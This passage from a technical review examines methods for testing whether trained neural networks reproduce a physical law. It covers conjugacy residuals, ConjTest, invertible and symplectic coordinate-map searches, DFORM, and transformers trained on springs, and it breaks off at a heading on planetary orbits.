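An exact equivalence either holds or fails, and for a trained network it practically always fails. Suppose a network has learned an undamped spring of frequency 1, and the learned system has eigenvalues −0.001 ± i instead of the true ±i. Over ten periods its oscillations keep about 94 percent of their amplitude, since e^(−0.001 × 20π) ≈ 0.94, so it is a good model for most purposes. But its orbits spiral in to rest while the true ones are closed, so the two systems are not topologically conjugate. The learned system is topologically conjugate to the spring with friction 3 in the second section, even though that spring returns to rest without oscillating.

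Suppose a second network has eigenvalues ±1.001i. After ten periods it is 0.063 radians ahead, so the error in its state is about 6 percent of the amplitude, as it is for the first network. The second network passes the test of orbit equivalence and the first fails it, while both fail the test of topological conjugacy. Neither test depends on the size of the error. Skufca and Bollt (2007), in *Relaxing conjugacy to fit modeling in dynamical systems*, therefore call conjugacy too rigid for deciding whether a simple model behaves like a physical system.

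### Structural stability

A system that stays in its class under every small enough change is stable in Smale's sense, and is usually called structurally stable. The classes are usually defined by topological conjugacy for maps and by orbit equivalence for flows.

A "small" change has to be small in its slopes as well as its values. The system x′ = −x has one equilibrium. Adding 0.01 sin(1000x) to the right-hand side changes it by at most 0.01, but the new system has seven equilibria because the added term is steep. A network's prediction error measures only values, so a low error does not rule out extra equilibria.

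Aleksandr Andronov and Lev Pontryagin introduced structural stability in 1937 and worked out which flows on a disc are stable, assuming that the flow enters the disc everywhere along its edge. The stable flows are those with finitely many equilibria and periodic orbits, all of them hyperbolic, and no path from one saddle (an equilibrium like that of a pendulum balanced upright) to another or back to itself. A damped spring meets these conditions. The network with eigenvalues −0.001 ± i also meets them, but only barely, because a change that cancels its slight friction moves it into a different class.

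Conservative systems fail for a general reason. Take any Hamiltonian system with a periodic orbit and add a small pull towards lower energy:

z′ = Ω∇H − ε∇H.

The first term does not change H, so H′ = −ε|∇H|². The energy now falls everywhere except at equilibria, so no path that starts elsewhere can return to its starting point. Every periodic orbit has disappeared, however small ε is, so the original system was not structurally stable.

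One could consider only perturbations that keep the system Hamiltonian, which would suit a network whose architecture conserves energy. After a small perturbation of this kind, a pendulum's energy function still has one minimum and one saddle. The perturbed pendulum is therefore orbit equivalent to the original, but not topologically conjugate to it, because the periods change.

If a physical law has a property that nearby systems lack, it is better to measure how badly the network violates that property than to ignore it. The glossary entry *Structurally stable* gives the usual reason for concentrating on properties that nearby systems share, which is that nobody can know a system exactly. Concentrating on those properties is sound when the question is whether a damped pendulum comes to rest. For a frictionless pendulum, it would mean ignoring the conservation of energy, the part of the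 law that a physicist would most want the network to have learned.

### An exact match by an imperfect map

One can relax the condition h(f(x)) = g(h(x)) in two ways. One can require the equation to hold exactly and accept a poor coordinate map h, or require a good map and allow some error in the equation.

Skufca and Bollt (2008), in *A concept of homeomorphic defect for defining mostly conjugate dynamical systems*, take the first course. They call any function that satisfies the equation a commuter, whether or not it is continuous or invertible. For tent maps they can calculate it. Let T be a symmetric tent map on the interval from 0 to 1 with height ν, and S a lopsided one whose peak has height b and stands at a. A commuter from T to S that sends the left half of one tent to the left side of the other must satisfy

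h(x) = (a/b) h(2νx) for x ≤ 1/2,
h(x) = 1 − ((1 − a)/b) h(2ν(1 − x)) for x > 1/2.

We can find h by putting any initial guess into the right-hand side and using the result as the next guess. Because a/b and (1 − a)/b are both less than 1, each round brings any two guesses closer together, so the process converges to a single function. For a = 0.25 and b = 0.9, the limit jumps upwards at x = 1/2 if ν is 0.72, leaving a gap of states in S that match no state in T. If ν is 0.73, the limit jumps downwards and sends several states of T to the same state of S. The symmetric map that is conjugate to S has a height between these two values.

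The homeomorphic defect is a weighted average of four failures:

λ(h) = α₁λ_onto + α₂λ_one-to-one + α₃λ_cont + α₄λ_inv,

where the weights add up to 1. The first term is the fraction of the target's states that h misses. The second measures how much one would have to remove to make h one-to-one. The third is the largest jump in h, and the fourth is the largest set of states that h squeezes into a single point. In one example, a map with a large hump and some small extra ones has a defect of about 0.074 when Skufca and Bollt compare it with a tent map of nearly the same height. A much lower tent map gives only about 0.009, although its graph lies further away. On the range of states where the motion stays in the long run, the humped map folds the interval much as the low tent does.

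A zero defect does not guarantee a conjugacy, because the definitions ignore sets of measure zero. A more serious problem is that two maps can have a small defect and still behave very differently. Skufca and Bollt alter a short piece of a tent map so that it has an attracting fixed point, and obtain a defect of 0.012 against the unaltered map. Almost every starting state of the altered map ends up at that fixed point, while typical states of the tent map keep moving chaotically. The defect is low because the calculation replaces the four terms with simpler ones that measure only the largest interval that h flattens, not the total length of all such intervals.

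The defect does not distinguish the nearly undamped oscillator from the spring with friction 3. Let h be any commuter from the true spring to the nearly undamped network. The true spring returns to x after time 2π, so h(x) must return to itself under the network's flow after the same time. Only the rest state does that, so h sends every state to rest. With equal weights, the defect is 0.625 in both cases. Skufca and Bollt designed their measure for chaotic maps of an interval. When the target is conservative, requiring the commuter equation to hold exactly brings back the rigidity they wanted to avoid.

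### An imperfect match by an invertible map

Glaz (2024), in *Efficient pseudometrics for data-driven comparisons of nonlinear dynamical systems*, takes the opposite course and requires h to be invertible. The conjugacy residual is then the gap between stepping and then translating, and translating and then stepping. Glaz measures this gap between two Koopman operators, and adds a second residual for the mismatch between recorded trajectories:

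r₁ = ‖Φ_g − CΦ_f‖,  r₂ = ‖Λ_f − C⁻¹Λ_gC‖.

Here Φ_f and Φ_g list the values of each system's Koopman eigenfunctions along a recording, Λ_f and Λ_g hold the eigenvalues, and C is a unitary matrix, the complex counterpart of a rotation or reflection. The deviation from conjugacy is √(r₁² + r₂²). It is a pseudometric, meaning it behaves like a distance except that two different systems can be at distance zero.

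Usually no single C minimizes both residuals. Glaz therefore finds the best C for each residual separately, which takes only standard matrix calculations, and uses the two solutions to estimate the smallest, largest and average deviation over all the reasonable compromises. The range can be wide, as with two models of a hopping leg, one driven by a muscle and the other by an electric motor, where the deviation ran from 0.29 to 0.86.

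In a test with a known answer, Glaz changed the coordinates of a system with a slow rate of −0.001 + i and a fast rate of −0.1 + 10i. The deviation was 7 × 10⁻¹³, which is zero up to rounding. When Glaz then raised the fast rate by 20 percent, the residual r₂ was 0.20. Raising the slow rate by 85 percent while lowering the fast one by 6 percent gave the same value. This is because r₂ depends on the absolute sizes of the errors, so a modest percentage error in the fast rate counts as much as a large one in the slow rate. The trajectories did distinguish the two cases, with a total deviation of 0.58 in the first and between 1.05 and 1.31 in the second.

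This approach gives a sensible ranking for the nearly undamped oscillator because r₂ compares eigenvalues, which a smooth conjugacy preserves but a topological one need not. If Λ holds the eigenvalues of the flow, the smallest possible r₂ between the network and the true spring is about 0.0014, compared with 3.0 between the spring with friction 3 and the true spring. But a small deviation does not prove a near-conjugacy, because the matrix C acts on functions and may not come from any map between states. The same objection applied to DSA. Glaz's theory also assumes separate eigenvalues, whereas a frictionless pendulum has a continuous range of frequencies.

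*Similarity Between Two Dynamical Systems* (2023) stays closer to the definition of conjugacy. It assigns a mismatch to every continuous invertible map with a continuous inverse, and the systems are conjugate if one of these maps has zero mismatch.

### ConjTest

ConjTest, introduced by Dłotko and colleagues, measures the conjugacy residual from recordings. It needs no equations for either system, but the user has to supply the candidate map h.

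Let A = (a₁, …, aₙ) be a recording of the first system and B a recording of the second. Choose a number of neighbours k and a number of steps t. For each state aᵢ, the procedure is as follows.

1. Collect the k recorded states in A that are nearest to aᵢ, including aᵢ itself. Call this set Uᵢ.
2. Step, then translate: move each state in Uᵢ forward t places in its recording and apply h.
3. Translate, then step: apply h to each state in Uᵢ, replace the result by the nearest recorded state in B, and move that forward t places.
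4. Find the Hausdorff distance d_H between the two resulting sets, which is the furthest that any point of either set lies from the other set.

Averaging over all n states and dividing by the diameter of B gives

ConjTest(A, B; k, t, h) = (1 / (n · diam B)) Σᵢ d_H( h(fᵗ(Uᵢ)), gᵗ(h̃(Uᵢ)) ),

where h̃ is h followed by the jump to the nearest recorded state. A score of 0.1 means that the two routes typically end a tenth of the diameter apart.

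Dłotko and colleagues prove that, for fixed n, k and t, the score tends to zero as B gets longer if h is a semiconjugacy, both systems are continuous, the second state space is closed and bounded, and B eventually comes arbitrarily close to every state in that space. Because h is a semiconjugacy, the only error comes from replacing a state with the nearest recorded one. The distance between the two shrinks as B fills the space, and continuity keeps the resulting error small t steps later.

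A single orbit of a frictionless spring cannot fill a range of energies. However, a weaker version of the theorem requires B to fill only the region that contains the translated states. If those states come from one orbit, B can be a recording of the corresponding orbit of the network. Covering a range of energies takes many recordings.

The proof does not use the assumption that h reaches every state, so a map that collapses every state onto a fixed point, like the one in the first section, also scores near zero. One should therefore also run the test from B to A with the inverse of h, which a collapsing map does not have.

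### Rotations, a torus and the logistic map

An undamped spring sampled at regular intervals moves through the same fraction of a turn around its orbit at each step, if progress is measured by time. The first experiments by Dłotko and colleagues therefore apply directly to such a spring. They used recordings of 2,000 states, with k = 5, t = 5 and a basic rotation of √2/10, or about 0.141 of a turn per step.

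| Comparison | Correct answer | Score forwards | Score backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rotation, different start | same system | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Same rotation in the coordinate x² | conjugate | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The previous pair with noise of up to ±0.05 | conjugate apart from noise | 0.142 | 0.181 |
| Rotation faster by 0.02 of a turn | not conjugate | 0.201 | 0.201 |
| Rotation twice as fast | not conjugate | 0.586 | 0.586 |
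| Torus to circle | semiconjugate forwards only | 0.001 | 0.270 |
| Logistic map to tent map | conjugate | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Logistic map, starts 0.2 and 0.21 | same system | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Logistic map, 4x(1 − x) and 3.99x(1 − x) | not conjugate | 0.099 | 0.059 |

The scores for rotations are easy to check. An error of 0.02 of a turn per step grows to 0.1 of a turn in five steps, and dividing by the circle's diameter of half a turn gives an expected score of 0.2. In the torus experiment, the state is two angles that advance at different rates, and h keeps only the first. Applying h before or after a step gives the same result, so the forward score is nearly zero. The map back cannot recover the second angle and always sets it to zero. The real second angle keeps moving, so the score rises to 0.270.

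The logistic–tent comparison used the exact formula for h from the second section and two recordings that began at corresponding states. So the two logistic recordings with different starts are a more realistic guide to the score of a correct match in practice.

Noise raised the score almost in proportion to its size. False nearest neighbours, an older technique that Dłotko and colleagues adapted, was far less robust. It pairs the recordings step by step and counts neighbouring states whose partners are far apart. On a scale from 0 to 1, it gave 0.998 for the same logistic map run from two different starting points, 1.0 for the slightly faster rotation, and only 0.393 for the rotation twice as fast.

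ConjTest can give a perfect score of zero to systems that are not conjugate, and this can easily happen with neural networks. Dłotko and colleagues took a recording of the Lorenz system, cut delay windows from one of its variables, and let h pair each state with the window from the same moment. The score was exactly 0.0 even for windows of a single measurement, which cannot be conjugate to the Lorenz system. With this h, the nearest recorded state to h(a) is h(a) itself, and its successor is the partner of a's successor, so applying h and then stepping forward always gives the same result as stepping forward and then applying h. When the windows came from a separate run, the score was 0.236. A researcher who pairs each physical state with the network's activations at the same moment would also get zero, whether or not the two systems are conjugate.

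The variant ConjTest⁺ replaces the translated neighbours with all recorded states in a surrounding region. For the single measurements from the same run, it gave 0.330 in one direction and 0.401 in the other. It takes more computing, but Dłotko and colleagues found it more reliable.

### What finite data can rule out

Without measurement error, a single state at which h(f(x)) differs from g(h(x)) would prove that h is not a conjugacy. Recordings give weaker evidence, because part of the difference may come from noise or from replacing h(x) with the nearest recorded state. A score that stays large as the recordings get longer is good evidence against h. In a trained network, one can avoid the replacement by setting the state to h(x) and running the network for one step.

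Such evidence counts only against the map that one tried. Another map might still work, and ruling out all of them requires an invariant.

No score can prove conjugacy from finite data alone. Dłotko and colleagues explain that an arbitrarily small change in a parameter can destroy a conjugacy while leaving finite recordings almost unchanged. An example is the pendulum in the fourth section that loses a millionth of its energy on each swing.

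With extra assumptions, finite tests can prove a weaker result. If the residual is at most ε at every tested state, every other state in the region lies within δ of a tested one, and neither route stretches distances by more than a factor L, then the residual is at most ε + 2Lδ throughout the region. If the target is also structurally stable, small enough bounds on the residual and its derivatives would imply an exact topological conjugacy, because the network, translated back into physical coordinates, would be close enough to the target. This could work for a damped pendulum, but no bound above zero is small enough for a frictionless one, because it is not structurally stable.

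A graded score also does not stop an overly flexible map from hiding a difference between two systems. The winding map from the second section is an exact conjugacy between the network and the spring with friction 3, so with enough recordings ConjTest would give that pair a score near zero. Detecting the difference requires restricting h to smooth maps.

### Choices to make before the test

The result can depend on the horizon, the time over which one compares the two routes. If h is the identity, the typical gap between the nearly undamped oscillator and the true spring is 3.5 percent of the amplitude over ten periods and 87 percent over a thousand. Someone who picks the horizon after seeing these figures can choose whether the network passes, so the horizon should come from the claim being tested. If the claim is that the network conserves energy for a hundred periods, the test has to run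 for a hundred periods.

Testing at a single horizon can also miss an error. In the rotation experiment, the rotation that is twice as fast gains 0.141 of a turn on the slower one per step. After seven steps it has gained 0.99 of a turn, so with t = 7 the score would drop from 0.586 to about 0.02. Testing several horizons with no common factor greater than 1 avoids this.

For chaotic systems, comparing trajectories over long horizons is uninformative. If the second system stretches distances by at most a factor L per step, a one-step residual of ε can grow to ε(1 + L + … + Lᵗ⁻¹) after t steps. For the tent map L is 2, so a residual of 0.001 can grow to the length of the whole interval in ten steps. A better test compares trajectories over short horizons from many starting states and uses invariants to compare long-run behaviour.

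The sampling region should be the set of states the claim is about, and it should include an equilibrium or recurrent motion for the reasons given in the section on easy equivalences. How states are sampled within the region also matters, because ConjTest averages over recorded states and a damped system spends most of a long recording near rest, where any two damped systems agree. For example, the displacement of the spring with friction 3 falls to about 1 percent of its starting value after 12 units of time, so almost nine tenths of the states in a recording of 100 units don't show how the spring came to rest. Drawing starting states evenly from the region and keeping the runs short prevents states near rest from dominating the average.

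There is no universal tolerance. Dłotko and colleagues note that their methods are not statistical tests, so the scores have no significance levels. In their results, the noisy but conjugate rotations scored higher than the two logistic maps that are not conjugate. A reasonable tolerance has to come from two control scores with the same noise, horizon and amount of data. The first compares the physical system with itself from different starting states. The second compares it with a version that has the smallest error that matters, such as a spring that is 1 percent too stiff. The tolerance should lie between these scores. If they overlap, there is not enough information to judge the network, and one needs less noise or a longer horizon before testing it.

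## Searching for the coordinate map with invertible networks

ConjTest needs a candidate map and CSA needs a family of candidates, but nobody can supply either for an ordinary trained network. One solution is to train a second network as h. If the search fails, either no suitable map exists or training did not find it. Most groups that have tried this worked on systems whose equations they already knew, so their results show how reliable the search is.

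### Autoencoders that learn a conjugacy

Bramburger, Brunton and Kutz (2021), in *Deep Learning of Conjugate Mappings*, trained an encoder as h and a decoder as its inverse, with a simple rule g between them. They recorded chaotic systems only when the state crossed a chosen surface. The rule that takes one crossing to the next is called a Poincaré map. The Rössler system has three variables, but its Poincaré map has only one and a roughly parabolic graph, so they set g(y) = c₁y + c₂y² and trained the encoder, the decoder and the two constants together.

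Their training objective penalised wrong predictions, reconstruction errors and any mismatch between the two routes around the commuting square. In some cases they also stretched the latent states to fill the interval from 0 to 1, because shrinking these states would have reduced the mismatch even with the wrong g.

For one strongly chaotic version of the Rössler system, the learned rule was 3.9661y − 4.6718y². Rescaling y turns this into the logistic map with a coefficient of 3.97 instead of 4. Fitting a quadratic directly to the crossings, without h, gave a coefficient of 3.67. From one random starting point, predictions stayed accurate for about seven crossings with h and two without it.

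*An Improved Autoencoder Conjugacy Network to Learn Chaotic Maps* (Carney, González-Tokman and colleagues, 2025) replaced the adjustable quadratic with the logistic map 4x(1 − x), computed through its exact conjugacy with the tent map. On data from this same logistic map, the new design had a prediction error of 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, compared with between 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ and 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ for the earlier design, which also failed to train from some starting values of c₁ and c₂. The new design's error was about 60 times higher for the doubling map, which sends x to the fractional part of 2x and is not conjugate to the logistic map.

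Another of their results shows that a low prediction error does not imply a conjugacy. For the map 3.9x(1 − x), the error was also 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. This map never produces a value above 0.975, while the tent map reaches every value from 0 to 1, so the two are not conjugate on that interval. A low error is still possible because the encoder and decoder are separate networks, and the prediction error does not measure whether the decoder undoes the encoder. For example, if the encoder leaves x unchanged and the decoder multiplies by 0.975, together they turn 4x(1 − x) into exactly 3.9x(1 − x).

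### Networks with an exact inverse

An invertible network avoids this problem because its inverse is exact for any setting of its weights. A common building block is the affine coupling layer, which splits the state into two parts, u and v, and computes

u_new = u,  v_new = v e^(s(u)) + t(u).

The functions s and t can be ordinary neural networks. The layer can be inverted by subtracting t(u) and then multiplying by e^(−s(u)), because it leaves u unchanged. The next layer changes u and leaves v unchanged. A stack of such layers can approximate a very wide range of smooth maps.

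For Hamiltonian systems, one can use canonical layers like those of the Hamilton–Jacobi Network, but without the dependence on time. They alternate between the steps

p → p + ∇V(q) and q → q + ∇T(p),

where V and T are learned functions. Such a network preserves every orbit's action, so it can reveal the actions of a system, provided it also matches the motion.

As early as 2019, in *Neural Canonical Transformation with Symplectic Flows*, Li, Dong and colleagues trained a symplectic network to map physical systems towards a set of independent harmonic oscillators. A pendulum can match such a set only approximately, because its period, unlike a harmonic oscillator's, depends on its amplitude.

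### The equation residual

Let x′ = f(x) be the system under study and y′ = g(y) a simpler one. A smooth conjugacy h must satisfy Dh(x) f(x) = g(h(x)), so one can train h by evaluating both sides at many random states and reducing the difference, called the equation residual. Calculating the residual does not require simulated trajectories.

Andrew He points out that the obvious form of the residual rewards the wrong kind of map. Suppose the system is x′ = −x and someone tries to match it to y′ = −2y with h(x) = εx. The two sides of the equation are −εx and −2εx. Their difference shrinks to zero as ε does, although the two rates remain different. He therefore applies the inverse of Dh and compares f(x) with

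Dh(x)⁻¹ g(h(x)),

which is the velocity at x that the reference and the map together imply. In the example, this velocity is −2x for every ε, while the true velocity is −x.

A second problem occurs near an equilibrium, where all velocities are small and even a large percentage error adds little to the total error. In a three-dimensional example with states between −1 and 1, the trained map had almost the right form at the equilibrium but changed abruptly within a distance of 0.01. Only about one random state in two million falls that close to the equilibrium. The learned eigenvalues included −0.56 ± 0.84i, while the true pair was −0.5 ± 2i, so the model oscillated at less than half the right frequency.

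To correct this, He divides the squared residual by the squared speed |f(x)|² and draws half of the states so that every tenfold range of distances from the equilibrium gets equal weight. The learned pair was then −0.50 ± 1.99i. The loss is a poor guide to whether h is a conjugacy. In a six-dimensional example, the uncorrected method's ordinary training loss was only about 20 percent higher than the corrected method's, but its trajectory error was about nine times as large.

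### Reference flows with adjustable invariants

He calls the complete model a neural vector field transformation. It consists of an invertible network h and a reference flow Ψₜ that one can calculate directly for any time t. To predict the state at time t, the model translates the present state into the reference coordinates, advances it there, and translates it back:

φₜ(x) = h⁻¹(Ψₜ(h(x))).

Because the inverse is exact, the model satisfies both defining properties of a flow even before training. The Van der Pol example in the second section showed that h cannot correct a mismatch in the invariants, so the reference needs adjustable parameters for all of them.

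| System | Reference flow | Adjustable invariants |
|---|---|---|
| Motion near a stable or unstable equilibrium | y′ = Ay | eigenvalues of the matrix A |
| Frictionless oscillation | rotation at a rate ω(J), with the action J constant | frequency at each action |
| Unstable equilibrium inside an attracting periodic orbit | rotation while the radius approaches a fixed value | growth rate at the equilibrium, contraction rate at the orbit, and the frequency at each |

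A pendulum experiment tested the search with and without these parameters. With an adjustable frequency curve ω(J), the average trajectory error over about five periods was 0.042. With a constant frequency, which makes the reference a spring, the error was 1.8. This failure is correct, since a pendulum and a spring follow different laws. The adjustable version was less reliable for small swings. Its frequency there was 14 percent off in one run, but in another run with the same settings it was at most 2.5 percent off anywhere.

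### Anchors and diagnostics

Different maps can give the same predictions. If h translates a system into y′ = Ay, then Bh translates it into y′ = BAB⁻¹y for any invertible matrix B. To select one map, He adds conditions called anchors, which require h(x*) = 0 and Dh(x*) = I at the equilibrium x*. The reference system must then have the same matrix of slopes as the original system, because P is the identity in the rule PA = BP from the second section.

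Anchors also keep the reference's equilibrium in the region under study. In one experiment, the true system had a saddle at the origin, while the reference started with a stable equilibrium. Without anchors, training moved the learned equilibrium to (21.8, −0.12), far outside the training region, which extended to 1.5 in each direction. Inside the region, the learned velocities were within about 8 percent of the true ones, even though the model had the wrong kind of equilibrium. Training had found the easy match between regions without equilibria described in the fifth section. With both anchors, the learned eigenvalues were 0.98 and −0.98, close to the true values of 1 and −1.

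A model can also fit short stretches of motion without being a conjugacy, in which case He calls it an interpolant. Three diagnostics help to detect this:

1. Measure the percentage error in velocity on spheres of different radii around the equilibrium. It should be about the same on all of them, and a rise towards the centre indicates wrong eigenvalues.
2. Measure how far Dh is from the identity on the same spheres. The deviation should be proportional to the radius.
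3. Translate true trajectories with h. They should be orbits of the reference, such as circles for a frictionless oscillator.

At a radius of 0.001 in the six-dimensional example, the first diagnostic gave a relative error of 2.6 for the uncorrected method and 0.019 for the corrected one.

The first two diagnostics check only the region near an equilibrium, so the third has to cover everything else. He treats it as the acceptance test but gives no numerical threshold. The plots of translated trajectories also show only the paths' shapes. A pendulum's swings would still appear as circles even if the reference gave them the wrong periods, so one should check the timing too, for example with the conjugacy residual.

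### Two Duffing oscillators in disguise

The most informative experiment by He tests whether the search can recover actions as well as frequencies. It starts with two separate copies of the Duffing oscillator from the third section and mixes their coordinates with a canonical map. The map first replaces q₁ by q₁ + 0.3p₁p₂² and q₂ by q₂ + 0.3p₁²p₂, then changes the momenta in the same way, using the new positions. In the resulting equations, the velocity of each of the four variables depends on all the others, but the frequencies and actions are still those of two independent oscillators.

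He trained two invertible networks to find coordinates in which each oscillator simply rotates. One was symplectic, with about 35,000 parameters. The other, with about 37,000, used coupling layers that do not have to preserve area. Both used the same form of reference, with adjustable frequencies. J₁ and J₂, defined as half the squared distances from the centre in the two latent planes, should equal the true actions.

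| Median error | Symplectic network | Unconstrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies of the two oscillators | 0.05% and 0.08% | 0.27% and 0.28% |
| Actions of the two oscillators | 0.2% and 0.2% | 10.2% and 26.8% |

The unconstrained network could get the frequencies right and the actions wrong because a smooth conjugacy preserves periods but not areas. Increasing every latent radius by 10 percent and adjusting the frequency curve to match would leave the predictions unchanged but make the latent actions 21 percent too large. An anchor at the equilibrium would fix the scale for the smallest orbits but not for the rest.

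He repeated the symplectic run with two other random seeds and got action errors of at most 0.22 percent each time. He gives action errors from only one run of the unconstrained network, so 10 and 27 percent may not be typical. But the theory predicts the difference between the two networks. The difference also shows that the distinction between a smooth conjugacy and a canonical one is measurable in practice, although both networks would have passed a test of the frequencies alone.

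### The wrong sense of rotation

An earlier run of the same experiment failed because the reference rotated anticlockwise, while the states of the oscillators move clockwise. The Jacobian determinant is always positive for a coupling network and 1 for a symplectic network, so neither can reverse the rotation by reflecting the plane. Training would have had to move both reference frequencies through zero, but only one changed sign. The average trajectory error was 3.5, compared with 0.05 in the successful run.

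The solution is to read the direction of rotation from the equations or the data before training. The direction matters when testing trained networks because a hidden layer might represent −q instead of q, which reverses the rotation without changing the law. A search should therefore also allow reflections, which for a canonical test means allowing the common factor r to be negative.

### A Van der Pol oscillator learned from data

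He failed to recover all the invariants of a Van der Pol oscillator from recordings alone, using 40 slightly noisy trajectories. In the best of several attempts, the frequency of the periodic orbit was within 0.03 percent of the true value, but the contraction rate towards the orbit was 1.400, compared with a true value of 1.684. An estimate taken directly from the data before training was closer, at 1.599.

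To find the cause, He fixed all the invariants at their true values and trained only h. The single-step error was nearly nine times as large as in the best attempt, so this network could fit the data better with a wrong contraction rate than with the right one. He concludes that the coupling network was not flexible enough to represent the true conjugacy.

This limits what a search can show about a trained network. If He's method had produced a contraction rate of 1.400 for a network that was meant to have learned the Van der Pol equation, the error could have come entirely from h. It is safer to measure invariants directly, as in the sixth section, and use the search to find out whether systems with matching invariants are equivalent.

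### BuSyNet

Germany, Bakarji and Najem (2026), in *Discovery of Symbolic Hamiltonian Expressions with Buckingham-Symplectic Networks*, also use a symplectic encoder to find actions and angles, but they want a formula for the energy as well. Their system, BuSyNet, first calculates the actions from recorded positions and momenta, using ∮ p dq and a period estimated by Fourier analysis. It then trains the encoder to reproduce them. Germany and colleagues call this step essential because the training problem would otherwise have too many unknowns. By contrast, the symplectic network in He's experiment found the actions without being given them.

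For a spring of stiffness k and mass m, BuSyNet returned the correct formula E = J√(k/m). But units alone determine this formula up to a constant, since no other product of powers of J, k and m has units of energy. Germany and colleagues fit the exponents using only a penalty for wrong units.

They also recovered the energy of a planet as a function of its actions, −1/(2(J_r + J_θ)²) in suitable units, where J_r describes its motion towards and away from the sun and J_θ its motion around it. They trained on a single circular orbit, for which J_r is zero, so the data contain no radial oscillation to learn the dependence on J_r from. The formula implies that the radial and angular frequencies are both 8, but they report a radial frequency of 0. Orbits with several energies and shapes would make a much stronger test. The nearly constant energy in BuSyNet's forecasts is also weak evidence, because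 the forecasts hold the actions fixed by design.

### Aligning recurrent networks

The idea of comparing trained networks by constructing a map between them predates most of this work. Bertalan, Dietrich and Kevrekidis built such maps in *Transformations Between Deep Neural Networks* (2020), using the networks' outputs and internal activations. They compared how networks respond to the same inputs, not how their states evolve.

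*DFORM* (Chen, Vedovati and colleagues, 2024) compares the dynamics of two systems by training an invertible network h to align their velocities. The score is the average cosine of the angle between the first system's velocity, translated by h, and the second system's velocity, so a score of 1 means that the velocities point in the same direction everywhere. The score ignores speed, so it tests for orbit equivalence with a nearly smooth map and cannot distinguish a swinging pendulum from an oscillating spring.

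Their h consists of layers of the form y = x + u(x), where u multiplies distances by at most a constant below 1. Such a layer is invertible, and x can be recovered from y by starting with any guess for x and repeatedly replacing it with y − u(x). To keep both directions accurate, they train one network for each direction and penalise the two when they fail to undo each other.

They first tested DFORM on pairs of two-dimensional systems that differed only by a linear change of coordinates, so the correct score was 1. Even when they kept the best of three runs, 12 of 60 pairs scored below 0.99. Equivalent pairs of 64-unit recurrent networks with random weights scored 0.925 on average and at least 0.89. Pairs of 32-variable linear systems scored 0.84 when a quarter of their eigenvalues differed in sign, although such pairs are not orbit equivalent. These experiments used different kinds of systems,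 but they suggest that matches and mismatches can have similar scores in high dimensions.

They then applied DFORM to 20 recurrent networks they had trained to remember a location on a circle and rotate it according to a cue. Ten networks received the cue as an input, and in the other ten the cue changed the connections between units. An older method that compares trajectories clearly separated the two designs, but most networks were similar under DFORM regardless of design. Most had a ring of slowly changing states, though the number of stable equilibria on the ring varied.

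Chen and colleagues argue that such networks may be functionally equivalent because noise moves their states around the ring in much the same way. This is reasonable for a memory task, but networks with different numbers of equilibria are not orbit equivalent, so a high DFORM score does not establish the equivalence it is meant to measure.

A later version of DFORM, in *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment*, represents h as a linear map, which can include reflections, followed by the flow of a learned differential equation. It gave two Van der Pol oscillators, with μ = 0.2 and μ = 2, a score of 0.971, although no smooth map can match their paths exactly, because near their resting point the first spirals outwards and the second does not. The paper also describes a setting that takes speed into account, which a test of a physical law would need.

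The later version can also compare a large network with a smaller system. It changes the coordinates of the whole network, then tests whether the first few follow the smaller system regardless of what the others do. If they do, and at the same speed, keeping only those coordinates gives a semiconjugacy. With a second condition, it searches for an invariant surface on which the network behaves like the smaller system. In an artificial 18-dimensional example, the method found an unstable periodic orbit that ordinary simulation would not have revealed.

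The same paper applies this to 30 networks of 100 units, each fitted to recordings of one person's brain activity at rest. The smaller system had a single attracting periodic orbit, and h was linear. Networks with a stable periodic orbit in simulations generally scored above 0.8. Most of the others scored lower, but some also scored highly.

### Using a trained network's own update

Only the two DFORM papers searched for a map that matches the dynamics of trained networks, and neither tested whether a network had learned a known physical law. Papers by He and by Carney and colleagues mostly started from known equations, while those by Bramburger and colleagues and by Germany and colleagues used simulated recordings. Using a trained network's own update instead changes the search in several ways.

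A network that predicts step by step has no velocity, so the condition becomes the commuting square h(f(x)) = g(h(x)), where f is the network's step and g is the physical flow over the same time. Comparing f(x) with h⁻¹(g(h(x))) in the network's own coordinates prevents h from reducing the error by shrinking distances. Unlike a recording, f can be evaluated at any state, including states very close to an equilibrium. But most combinations of activations never occur when the network runs on its own predictions, so the search should concentrate on the surface the network reaches.

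The adjustable frequency curve in He's method would fit a network that had learned a Duffing oscillator as easily as one that had learned a pendulum. A good fit would therefore show only that the network contains some frictionless oscillator. To test for the pendulum's law, one must either use the pendulum's frequency curve from the start or compare the fitted curve with it.

A frictionless reference cannot exactly match a network whose swings slowly lose energy. One could add an adjustable decay rate to the reference, and the fitted rate would measure how badly the network violates energy conservation. To require that h be symplectic, one would also need to choose and check a symplectic form for the activations, as the fifth section describes.

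The disguised oscillators in He's work suggest a control for failed searches. One can simulate the correct law, disguise it with a known invertible map about as complicated as the network's encoding might be, and run the same search on the result. If the search cannot find this known match, its failure on the trained network is not evidence that the network has learned the wrong law.

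## Testing a network that predicts planetary orbits

Planetary motion has become a standard example in the debate over whether transformers learn physical laws. Most of that debate is about whether a network represents forces. But a planet's motion around a single star can also be described exactly without forces, using an ellipse and the planet's position along it. A network that uses this description can have the right dynamics and still fail a test for forces.

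### Transformers that predict springs

In an earlier study of a simpler system, Kantamneni and colleagues trained 25 small transformers on 5,000 recordings of undamped springs with different frequencies and time steps. Each network read a series of positions and velocities and predicted the next pair. The researchers considered three methods a network might use. Two are approximations that work only for short time steps. The third multiplies the position and velocity by a matrix that applies the spring's exact flow over one time step.

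The evidence favoured the exact flow. Its matrix explained up to 78 percent of the variance in a network's hidden states, compared with 53 and 42 percent for the matrices of the other two methods. Kantamneni and colleagues then replaced hidden states with ones calculated from the exact matrix alone, and 18 of the 25 networks still predicted better than guessing the average. This is a weak test, but the errors were about a tenth of those for the other two methods. When they changed the time step in the matrix before replacing the hidden states, the exact flow also produced the predictions that best followed the new time step.

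These networks had to infer a different flow for each spring from its recording, so the result is evidence about the law of springs, not just about one spring. But the result did not extend to springs with friction, where the exact matrix accounted for at most 16 percent of the variance and the interventions failed.

### Accurate orbits and inaccurate forces

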